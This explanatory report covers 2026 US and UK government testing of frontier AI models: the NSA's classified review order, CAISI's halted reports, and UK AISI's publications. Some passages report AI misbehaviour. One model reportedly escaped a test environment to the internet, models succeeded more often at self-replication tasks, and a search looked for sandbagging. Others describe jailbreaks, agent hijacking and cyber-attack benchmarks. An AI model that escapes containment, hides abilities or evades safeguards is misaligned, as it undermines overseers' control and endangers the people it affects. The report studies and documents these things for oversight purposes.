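Under clause (c), the section cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit. David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, further played down the burden on companies, writing that the government would review only models that are a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The phrase "step-change" does not appear in the order.

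The order does not define a covered model or provide new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out. The report also warned that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that gathering companies' sensitive details in federal systems could create a new target for spies. The testing process covers only hacking. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a line-by-line commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, James Sanders noted that the 30-day window applies only to models that a company plans to release externally. A developer could run a model with strong hacking skills inside its own laboratory for months without entering the process.

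### What the NSA director controls

The order gives the NSA director more influence over the results than any other official, but its wording leaves the extent of that influence unclear. The lead agencies are to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence assigns "such a determination" to the director. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Senator Ted Budd took this to mean that the director decides when to share assessments with developers. The phrase more naturally refers to deciding which models are covered, which would leave the three lead agencies to decide jointly what to share. On either reading, a developer has no right to see its own results.

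Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can refuse to take part but cannot refuse the classification. He called the test "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). His objection is strongest for released models, which the NSA can test as any other customer could. To test an unreleased model, the agency would normally need the developer's cooperation. The order also attaches no legal duty to the classification, but the government can pressure companies in other ways. Caleb Withers, another of the CNAS researchers, noted that Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk after declining to make its models available to the Pentagon for "all lawful purposes".

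The director's two tasks also conflict. In October Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch mistakes. She proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as those MITRE and MIT run, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision.

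Daniel Remler of CNAS accepted that the NSA has the technical skill but called CAISI's absence from the lead agencies "a mystery". He said giving the decision to an intelligence agency might send the wrong message to allies considering American technology. Foreign governments have reason to wonder whether an agency that carries out cyber operations would tell them about every flaw it finds with a new model.

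### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the voluntary framework, and on 3 August the White House announced that it was final. Officials did not release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. They also declined to say who had seen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. They confirmed that they had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and had no plan to publish the details, according to a column in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

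Semafor has since cited a Politico report that the tests would cover only American developers' top models. The White House has also excluded open-weight models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). These models are the hardest to control after release, because users can strip their safeguards and developers cannot recall them. British ministers took the opposite approach in February 2025, when they told UK AISI to test models "open or closed".

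On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to all models, but he did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that the company had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive" (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Neither the government nor a company has to publish the results or acknowledge that a review took place.

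The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House to ask for the text. Two days after the announcement, De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) made a more detailed case for disclosure. She accepted that governments can reasonably review models with strong hacking skills before release, as they do other technologies with civilian and military uses. But she pointed out that export rules for encryption and computer chips have long combined public thresholds with secret methods of assessment. A company could compare its product with the published figure and know whether it needed permission. She argued that the government could publish a similar trigger for AI models and keep the tests classified.

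Semafor's columnist was less worried for two reasons. He thought there was not yet much of a method to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. He also thought the real purpose was to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. The second reason justifies keeping the test questions and perhaps some results secret, but it does not explain why the government should also withhold the rules for companies or the names of participants.

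Sanders of CNAS noted that the secrecy is unusual, because evaluators routinely publish methods and results, even for dangerous abilities, and keep only the questions private. He saw one practical advantage in a classified threshold, which is that officials can adjust it more freely than a public one. Models improve every year, so a fixed public threshold would eventually cover a large share of them. However, outsiders have to trust that officials adjust a secret threshold fairly.

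### One model on two routes

The table shows the effect of the change by following an unreleased model from its developer to the final result. The 2024 example is the joint US-UK test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 2026 column describes what the order allows, because nobody has published an account of a completed review.

| Step | 2024 route | 2026 route |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hands over the model | Anthropic gave US AISI and UK AISI access under agreements it could end | The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model |
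| Officials run the tests | Staff of the two institutes used public and private tasks | Cleared staff use a classified benchmark |
| Someone draws a conclusion | The institutes reported scores beside those of three other models and gave no verdict | The NSA director decides whether the model is "covered" |
| The developer learns the findings | Both institutes gave Anthropic initial findings before release | The agencies share assessments "as appropriate" |
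| Others get early access | The joint process had no such step | The government and the developer choose trusted partners |
| The public learns the findings | Four weeks after release, the institutes published methods, scores and error margins, but not UK AISI's biology results | Nobody has to publish anything |

The last step, to classified benchmarks, makes the biggest difference to outside scientists. In 2024 a university laboratory could check the American scores by running the public biology questions and the 40 public cyber challenges itself, which it cannot do with a classified benchmark. A developer may also learn that its model is covered without learning which skill put it over the threshold, so it would not know which safeguards to improve.

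Astra is the only model that a developer has publicly confirmed submitting. Altman confirmed that the review took place but did not reveal Astra's score or whether the NSA director designated it as covered. He described the review as part of working closely with "the safety institutes in the U.S., the U.K. and elsewhere", so CAISI may have done some of the testing. Transformer had already cited reports that CAISI would play a "crucial" role under the framework.

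The 2026 route exists alongside the older one. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models much as it had under Biden, and its agreements with companies remain in force. A developer can therefore have the same model tested twice, by CAISI under its own agreement and by the NSA's group under the order.

### CAISI's leaders and the Anthropic export order

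In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month.

Fall left in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson said he had resigned, while a department official said his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Both accounts may be true, but NIST had called him simply the centre's director when he announced the May agreements. None of the available accounts includes evidence that anyone forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. Officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so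 by early November.

The main test of CAISI's influence came while Fall was in charge. On 9 June Anthropic launched two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. On 12 June Lutnick wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, ordering the company to suspend exports of both models and to stop foreign nationals from using them, whether they lived in the United States or abroad. Anthropic said it could comply only by shutting the models down for everyone. According to Global Government Forum, the government acted because officials feared that foreign intelligence services could get the models, and because they believed they had found a way around a safeguard meant to stop people using Fable to find software flaws for cyber-attacks. Anthropic replied that the method turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find. It said governments should be able to block unsafe releases,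 but through a transparent process based in law.

The shutdown lasted 19 days, by De Mooy's count. It began ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the government imposed it under separate export powers. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary process would have to consider that. De Mooy also described a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, for which the government published no criteria.

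The disagreement with Anthropic was about how much harm a particular jailbreak made possible, which CAISI had the skills to measure. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, and Fall received a briefing on its technical abilities. But Transformer described the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources. CAISI did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether the findings supported the order or officials ignored them.

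CAISI is also small, with about $15 million for the year from a $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year loan. UK AISI had almost six times as much. Members of the House Science Committee have backed the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. An earlier draft of a broader bill would have authorised $100 million. Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense department, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth can conflict with a tester's. A move to the Defense Department would put the main civilian tester in the same department as the NSA.

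### The White House and the intelligence chief

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

On 12 October The Information reported that the White House planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, according to CNA's summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A November Associated Press story, which ran in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, described a looser arrangement. Two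 former officials said staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money.

The White House was also giving intelligence officials a larger part in AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's AI work, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other members he named were the Pentagon's research chief and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). None of them came from the Commerce Department. The group reports directly to Trump and Wiles (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord,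 Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). Its announced tasks concern relations with companies, consumers, religious groups and others, and do not include model testing.

In September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* that the NSA would create five mission centres, including one for AI, beginning in October. In a June memorandum, Trump had directed the agency to work with companies through its existing AI Security Center on protecting data centres and advanced AI systems. The new centre would give AI the same rank as the NSA's work on China and cyber operations, but it is not publicly known whether it will run the classified tests.

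In November Cairncross lost his post as National Cyber Director. Trump planned to nominate Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him. She could not serve as acting director while the Senate considered her, so Clayton took over temporarily, a White House official told MeriTalk on 23 November.

The change affects testing because the NSA director must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding that a model is covered. While Clayton holds that post, this means consulting the head of the intelligence community, to which the NSA belongs. The order does not require consultation with anyone whose job is to represent outside scientists or the public. If Clayton also inherited Cairncross's part in managing CAISSI, the country's top intelligence official would help oversee the civilian testers too. Public accounts leave it unclear whether he did.

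### Whether the new name or the new models drove the shift

CAISI got its name almost a year before the order, and Lutnick's instructions at the time were for unclassified work. The main evidence that the renaming helped move testing toward classified channels is the May 2026 agreements. NIST said CAISI had renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, so remaking the institute did change the terms on which companies provide models. But NIST did not attribute the provision for classified testing to either the directives or the plan.

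Concern about the models themselves better explains the timing. In spring 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials. Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* linked the push for closer oversight to the controversy over Mythos, and Global Government Forum wrote that the June order followed concern about the cyber risks of Anthropic's models. The order's scope also fits this explanation, since the classified process covers only hacking, while CAISI's 2025 tasks also included biological and chemical weapons. If officials had been carrying out the agenda behind the renaming, they would probably have included those weapons.

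Some of the change came before Mythos. One of Axios's sources said that officials had been working on the Pentagon-led framework before the model's release. Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already directed the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to develop rapid classified tests of models' offensive cyber abilities, and the agency joined TRAINS the next month. Analysts disagree about how sharply policy turned. The Congressional Research Service treats the 2026 order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety to AI security since Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* describes a change of direction, because Trump's earlier AI orders were mostly meant to reduce regulation. Testing policy changed less than the law firm suggests, because classified cyber tests at the NSA were already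 official policy under Biden. The 2026 order added the threshold for "covered" models and the selection of trusted partners.

Neither explanation accounts for why the government chose the NSA over CAISI. Biden's memorandum had set a precedent for that choice, and the NSA specialises in finding and exploiting software flaws. By June CAISI was also a small centre on its second director in two months, and the White House distrusted the company where the first choice for director had worked. If the government had kept the institute's old name, it would still have faced Mythos and could still have drawn on the NSA's expertise, but it might have given the civilian institute a larger share of the work.

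## What the US institute publishes

CAISI was the main US agency publishing test results on AI models, so its loss of influence to the NSA also threatened the public record of those results. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it and its predecessor had published only five reports on particular models. Every report since the renaming has assessed Chinese models. In June, White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Two more came out in July, and no others had appeared by late November.

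### The published reports

The table lists the reports on particular models and leaves out guidance and posts about testing methods.

| Published | Model | Country | Domains tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 (two reports with UK AISI) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic); o1 (OpenAI) | US | Biology, cyber, software and AI development; safeguards for Claude | Known jailbreaks got Claude to answer most harmful requests |
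| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics, security, censorship | Behind the best US models, with serious security weaknesses |
| 12 December 2025 (tested in November) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | China | Cyber, software engineering, science, mathematics, censorship | Strongest Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models; heavily censored in Chinese |
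| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics | About eight months behind the US frontier |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | China | General capabilities, cyber, safeguards and security | Probably the strongest open-weight model at its release |
| 23 July 2026 (with UK AISI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | China | Cyber | Well below the strongest US models; its safeguards did not prevent attempted attacks |

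NIST's lists have gaps, so another report could exist. Its list of the centre's releases up to June 2026 omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report, and its general list of AI news omitted GLM-5.2 in mid-November.

American models appear in CAISI's five reports only for comparison. The last report about an American model came out six months before the institute was renamed CAISI. NIST presented the DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 as a response to the AI Action Plan. The plan explains why CAISI has published reports on Chinese models, but not why it has published none on American ones.

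Access may be part of the reason. CAISI can test an open model and publish the scores without permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements whose terms are mostly private. However, US AISI had a similar agreement with Anthropic in 2024 and still published a detailed report on Claude.

### Five reports from more than 40 evaluations

Edwards (2026) correctly reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had "completed" the 40 evaluations that NIST counted in its announcement of 5 May 2026. Several news sites incorrectly wrote that the centre had published all of them.

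By that date the five published reports covered seven models, counting the three DeepSeek models separately. If each of the 40 evaluations covered one model, the public had seen full results for fewer than one in five. NIST did not explain what it counts as an evaluation. The main chart in CAISI's DeepSeek V4 Pro report uses results from 35 models, so some of the 40 may be comparison runs whose results the public saw only in that chart.

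Some of the unpublished work concerned unreleased models, which developers have commercial reasons to keep secret. Those reasons weaken once a model is on sale.

Test findings can also reach the public through a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. In July 2026 Transformer compared the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Both companies' cards listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing of note, or the companies may have left its findings out, but in either case the cards did not make up for the missing reports.

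### How CAISI measured the Chinese lag

The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much CAISI disclosed before the reported halt. CAISI (2026) tested the model on nine benchmarks and combined the scores using item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students by their answers to exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>. The probability that the model solves the task is

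p<sub>ij</sub> = σ(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, it has a 50% chance. CAISI staff looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, gave the five domains equal weight, and put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success.

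DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task, so if V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

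CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance to avoid choosing tests that suited its conclusion. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond score to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model on price and ability, on five of seven benchmarks. But readers must take the eight-month figure partly on trust, because outsiders cannot rerun PortBench and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it.

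### The removed announcement and the June instruction

The Commerce Department removed the announcement of the three May agreements from its website without explanation. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that White House officials had ordered CAISI to remove the text while they completed Executive Order 14409. The story also ran in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The trade press had already summarised the announcement, so most of its content remained public.

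The Journal's unnamed sources said that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

White House spokeswoman Liz Huston neither confirmed nor denied this. She told the Journal that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and that the administration was working closely together. She also praised Cairncross, who was still in his post at the time. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that neither the White House nor CAISI had immediately responded to its questions.

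The evidence for the instruction comes almost entirely from the Journal's sources. Gizmodo relied on the Journal, as did the members of Congress who later wrote to the administration. Transformer stated in July that the administration had stopped the reports, but it cited its own two sources only for the claim that testing continued. Nobody has published the instruction itself. Still, Huston had an opportunity to deny it and did not, and the Journal's sources gave specific details about who issued it and how long it applied.

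The motive is less certain. The Journal reported that the instruction came amid growing concern about models such as Anthropic's Mythos. If officials feared that publishing details of the models' hacking skills would help attackers, they had a reason to withhold them. But some of the Journal's sources described a power struggle and saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model testing. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had urged the administration to preserve the centre's role.

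### Two reports in July

Despite the halt, on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, NIST released a 21-page report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2. It judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2.

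CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks and to agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. But NIST (2026) cautioned that users who host the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

Six days later CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to make its weights available for download by 27 July. The report came out before that date. It covers only hacking and uses two main tests.

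ExploitBench, developed by Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's computer. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20.

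The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps over ten attempts, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once, while the two best models finished it six and seven times.

The institutes concluded that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack. Kimi K3's score for overall cyber skill is also less certain than the other models' scores because it is based on ExploitBench alone. The testers ran fewer tests than usual because of how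 the model was hosted.

The American models ran with their safeguards off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Its lower scores therefore do not show that it is less dangerous when ordinary people use it, because they may get more help with an attack from a weaker model without effective safeguards than from a stronger one that refuses.

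The Kimi K3 report consists almost entirely of cyber results, which suggests that publishing them is not completely banned. British involvement might explain its release, but not that of the GLM-5.2 report, which CAISI published alone. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, relaxed the instruction or approved each report separately, but none has given an explanation. An exemption for Chinese models would fit both the AI Action Plan and the reports' main message that American models lead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* highlighted the same lead in CAISI's chart of the two countries' cyber skills, which shows both improving.

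### The missing findings on censorship

The AI Action Plan called for findings on censorship, and CAISI published them in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek and again for Kimi K2 Thinking.

For its Kimi K2 Thinking report, CAISI asked each model a set of questions in four languages and calculated the average share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that its answers matched. In Chinese, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26%, as much as those of DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. The share was 7% in English and minimal in Spanish and Arabic.

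The reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no censorship results, so the charge that these findings stopped appearing is correct for both. But CAISI released the V4 Pro report on 1 May 2026, more than a month before the Journal's story, so the June instruction cannot explain the omission there. The narrow scope of the Kimi K3 tests is enough to explain the omission from that report.

CAISI may have stopped running the censorship tests or may have kept the results to itself. Leaving the results out did not breach the plan, which called for publication only "as appropriate", but the public lost a measure of political content that the administration had requested.

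### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese systems (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's part in testing and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", which leaves room for secrecy. His office was blunter when it released the letter four days later under the headline *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

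The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks after the letter. Budd may have influenced that decision, but no official has connected the two.

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August. He objected to CAISI's lack of a permanent director and to what he called its "refusal to publish findings on PRC [People's Republic of China] AI content manipulation" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the removal of the web text and the block on assessment reports, and to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda and censorship.

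Khanna also asked how the department would prevent incidents like one in August, when Kimi K3 reportedly escaped a test environment and reached the open internet. He thought the instability at CAISI was especially risky because Chinese models might be only three to six months behind American ones. In May, CAISI had estimated the gap at eight months, though its July findings on GLM-5.2 were closer to his range.

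He asks in his letter why CAISI "was blocked from publishing model assessment reports," but he also quotes the Kimi K3 report, which CAISI had helped publish three weeks earlier. This weakens his premise that CAISI was blocked from publishing. His complaint about censorship findings is stronger because it does not depend on publication having stopped completely.

Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. No reply to either letter is public. The Associated Press later asked the White House specific questions about the centre and received only a general statement about Trump's Super Intelligence Force and American leadership.

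### What has appeared since July

The centre, now called CAISSI, has continued to publish guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten recommended practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance covers cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's controls. The AI system is the source of the harm in these cases, rather than an attacker's target as in an ordinary cyber incident. Such cases are part of what the British institute calls loss of control, which is not on Lutnick's list of tasks for the centre.

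In November NIST published the results of a workshop on AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants. The agency plans to update its general guidance on responding to cyberattacks and to cover harm from AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On 24 November NIST asked for public comments on a CAISSI draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the extra help a person gets from an AI model.

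Some test results have come out through a private partner, Scale AI. On 28 October the company released DualChem, a set of 600 questions on dual-use chemistry developed with CAISSI under a partnership dating from February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported that Scale had tested about 30 frontier models, that their accuracy was typically about 50%, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. Scale keeps the questions private.

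The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (8 November 2026) that CAISSI "has stopped publishing its research". That is too broad, given the guidance and the uplift draft that followed, but it fits the record on individual models. In mid-November, NIST's list of AI news showed no model evaluation after Kimi K3. On 24 November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page still featured the GLM-5.2 report under its news and still listed leading unclassified evaluations as one of the centre's tasks.

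As of December 2026, the halt on reports about individual models therefore appears to remain in effect, at least in practice. The Journal's sources had said it would last while the government implemented the executive order, and the White House declared the order's testing framework final on 3 August. But both reports that broke the halt came out before that date, and none has come out since, apart from an update to the Kimi K3 report on 12 August. No official has publicly confirmed the halt or announced its end.

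## What the UK institute publishes and what it withholds

UK AISI kept publishing when CAISI stopped releasing reports on individual models. Between June and late October 2026 it put out 19 blog posts, including test results for American models and an account of a serious failure in its own testing. Its output has grown since it was renamed in February 2025. But the institute has kept its most sensitive test material private since its first months, and in chemistry and biology it gives so little detail that outsiders can't check its findings.

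### Counting the output

The UK AI Security Institute lists its blog posts from 5 February 2024 onward. The list has 25 posts from the year before the renaming, about two a month, and 72 from then until 26 October 2026, about three and a half a month. The table sorts them by main subject, based on their titles and summaries. Another reader might place a few differently.

| Main subject | Before the renaming (12 months) | After the renaming (20 months) |
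|---|---|---|
| Announcements, partnerships, grants and plans | 11 | 15 |
| Tools and testing methods | 5 | 14 |
| Safeguards and safety cases | 4 | 6 |
| Tests across several fields, and overviews | 4 | 2 |
| Alignment, control and loss of control | 0 | 15 |
| Cyber skills | 0 | 9 |
| Society, human influence and crime | 1 | 9 |
| Chemistry and biology alone | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Excluding announcements, the institute went from publishing a little over one post a month to nearly three. Only the row for tests across several fields shrank, because the institute moved toward reports on one field at a time. Six posts after the renaming report tests of named models, compared with two before it.

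UK AISI also released more software. Before February 2025 it had published Inspect, its program for running model tests, and a collection of ready-made tests for it. Since then it has released at least six more tools, including ControlArena and Transect, which helps testers follow what an AI agent did during a long task. UK AISI lists research papers on a separate page, so the table undercounts them. It had ten papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2025.

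These counts give a short note about a partnership the same weight as a long technical report. They also don't adjust for staff growth. UK AISI had two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 that May, and it now has over 100 technical staff, according to UK AISI. If those figures are comparable, the staff roughly tripled or quadrupled while the monthly number of research posts rose about two and a half times, so each researcher may be publishing less than before.

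Nobody outside the institute knows how many tests it has run. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, but its list of posts had named only five as test subjects. By that measure, its record was no more complete than CAISI's.

### The written rules

Under its February 2024 policy, UK AISI kept its methods confidential and published selected results. In its May 2025 research agenda, the renamed UK AI Security Institute went further, writing that "we cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work was sensitive. The earlier policy could keep the public from learning how the institute tested for a danger, and the 2025 wording could also keep it from learning that the institute was looking for that danger at all.

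The agenda also describes how the institute expects its research to have an effect. Staff brief officials in the UK and US governments and "national security partners", turn findings into standards, and tell developers about weaknesses in their models, all of which they can do without publishing results.

The written rules therefore became more restrictive after February 2025, but UK AISI had already withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. Anyone can request records from a UK government department under the Freedom of Information Act, but the department may refuse on grounds that include national security and commercial interests, which the institute's own policy also protects. How far a developer can block or delay a finding depends on the terms under which it gave access to its model.

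### The Frontier AI Trends Report

On 18 December 2025, UK AISI published its broadest set of results so far, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It covers two years of tests on models released between 2022 and October 2025.

In cyber security, the best models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from less than 9% in late 2023. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete at least one task meant for an expert with ten years' experience. It also measured the length of task that models could complete half the time, based on expert estimates of how long each task would take a skilled person. That length grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling about every eight months. The institute treated eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real pace may have been faster.

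Testers found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they examined, but the effort varied a lot. An expert needed ten minutes and a publicly known trick to get one system to answer requests about biological misuse. Doing the same with a system released six months later took over seven hours and a newly invented attack, about 40 times the effort. The report also found that a model's resistance to attack had little connection to how capable it was and depended mostly on how much work the developer had put into protecting it.

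In tests related to loss of control, success on 11 self-replication tasks rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% for two models in summer 2025. The models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. Institute staff also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. They found no model that reasoned openly about doing so. The institute acknowledged that the search could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its reasons.

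The Trends Report doesn't name any model or company. The institute said it wanted to show trends, not compare developers. This makes the report less useful than the 2024 joint report, which named the Claude model whose safeguards failed. A bank or hospital reading the Trends Report learns that one leading system was 40 times harder to break than another, but not which one it is using. Companies are probably more willing to give access to their models if bad results appear without their names, although the institute did not give this as a reason.

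UK AISI planned to publish regular editions. Its list of posts showed no second edition by late October 2026.

### Named models in 2026

The institute named models more often the following year, mainly in cyber security. In spring 2026 it published its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which improved somewhat on isolated hacking challenges and significantly on multi-step simulated attacks. A few weeks later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these simulations. Judging by the description in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), this was The Last Ones, the simulated company attack that the two institutes later used to test Kimi K3.

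Other posts updated the Trends Report. In May the institute wrote that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every few months, that the doubling had sped up, and that recent models were ahead of its earlier trends. In a later post it reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI published its own estimate for GLM-5.2, also four months, at about the same time.

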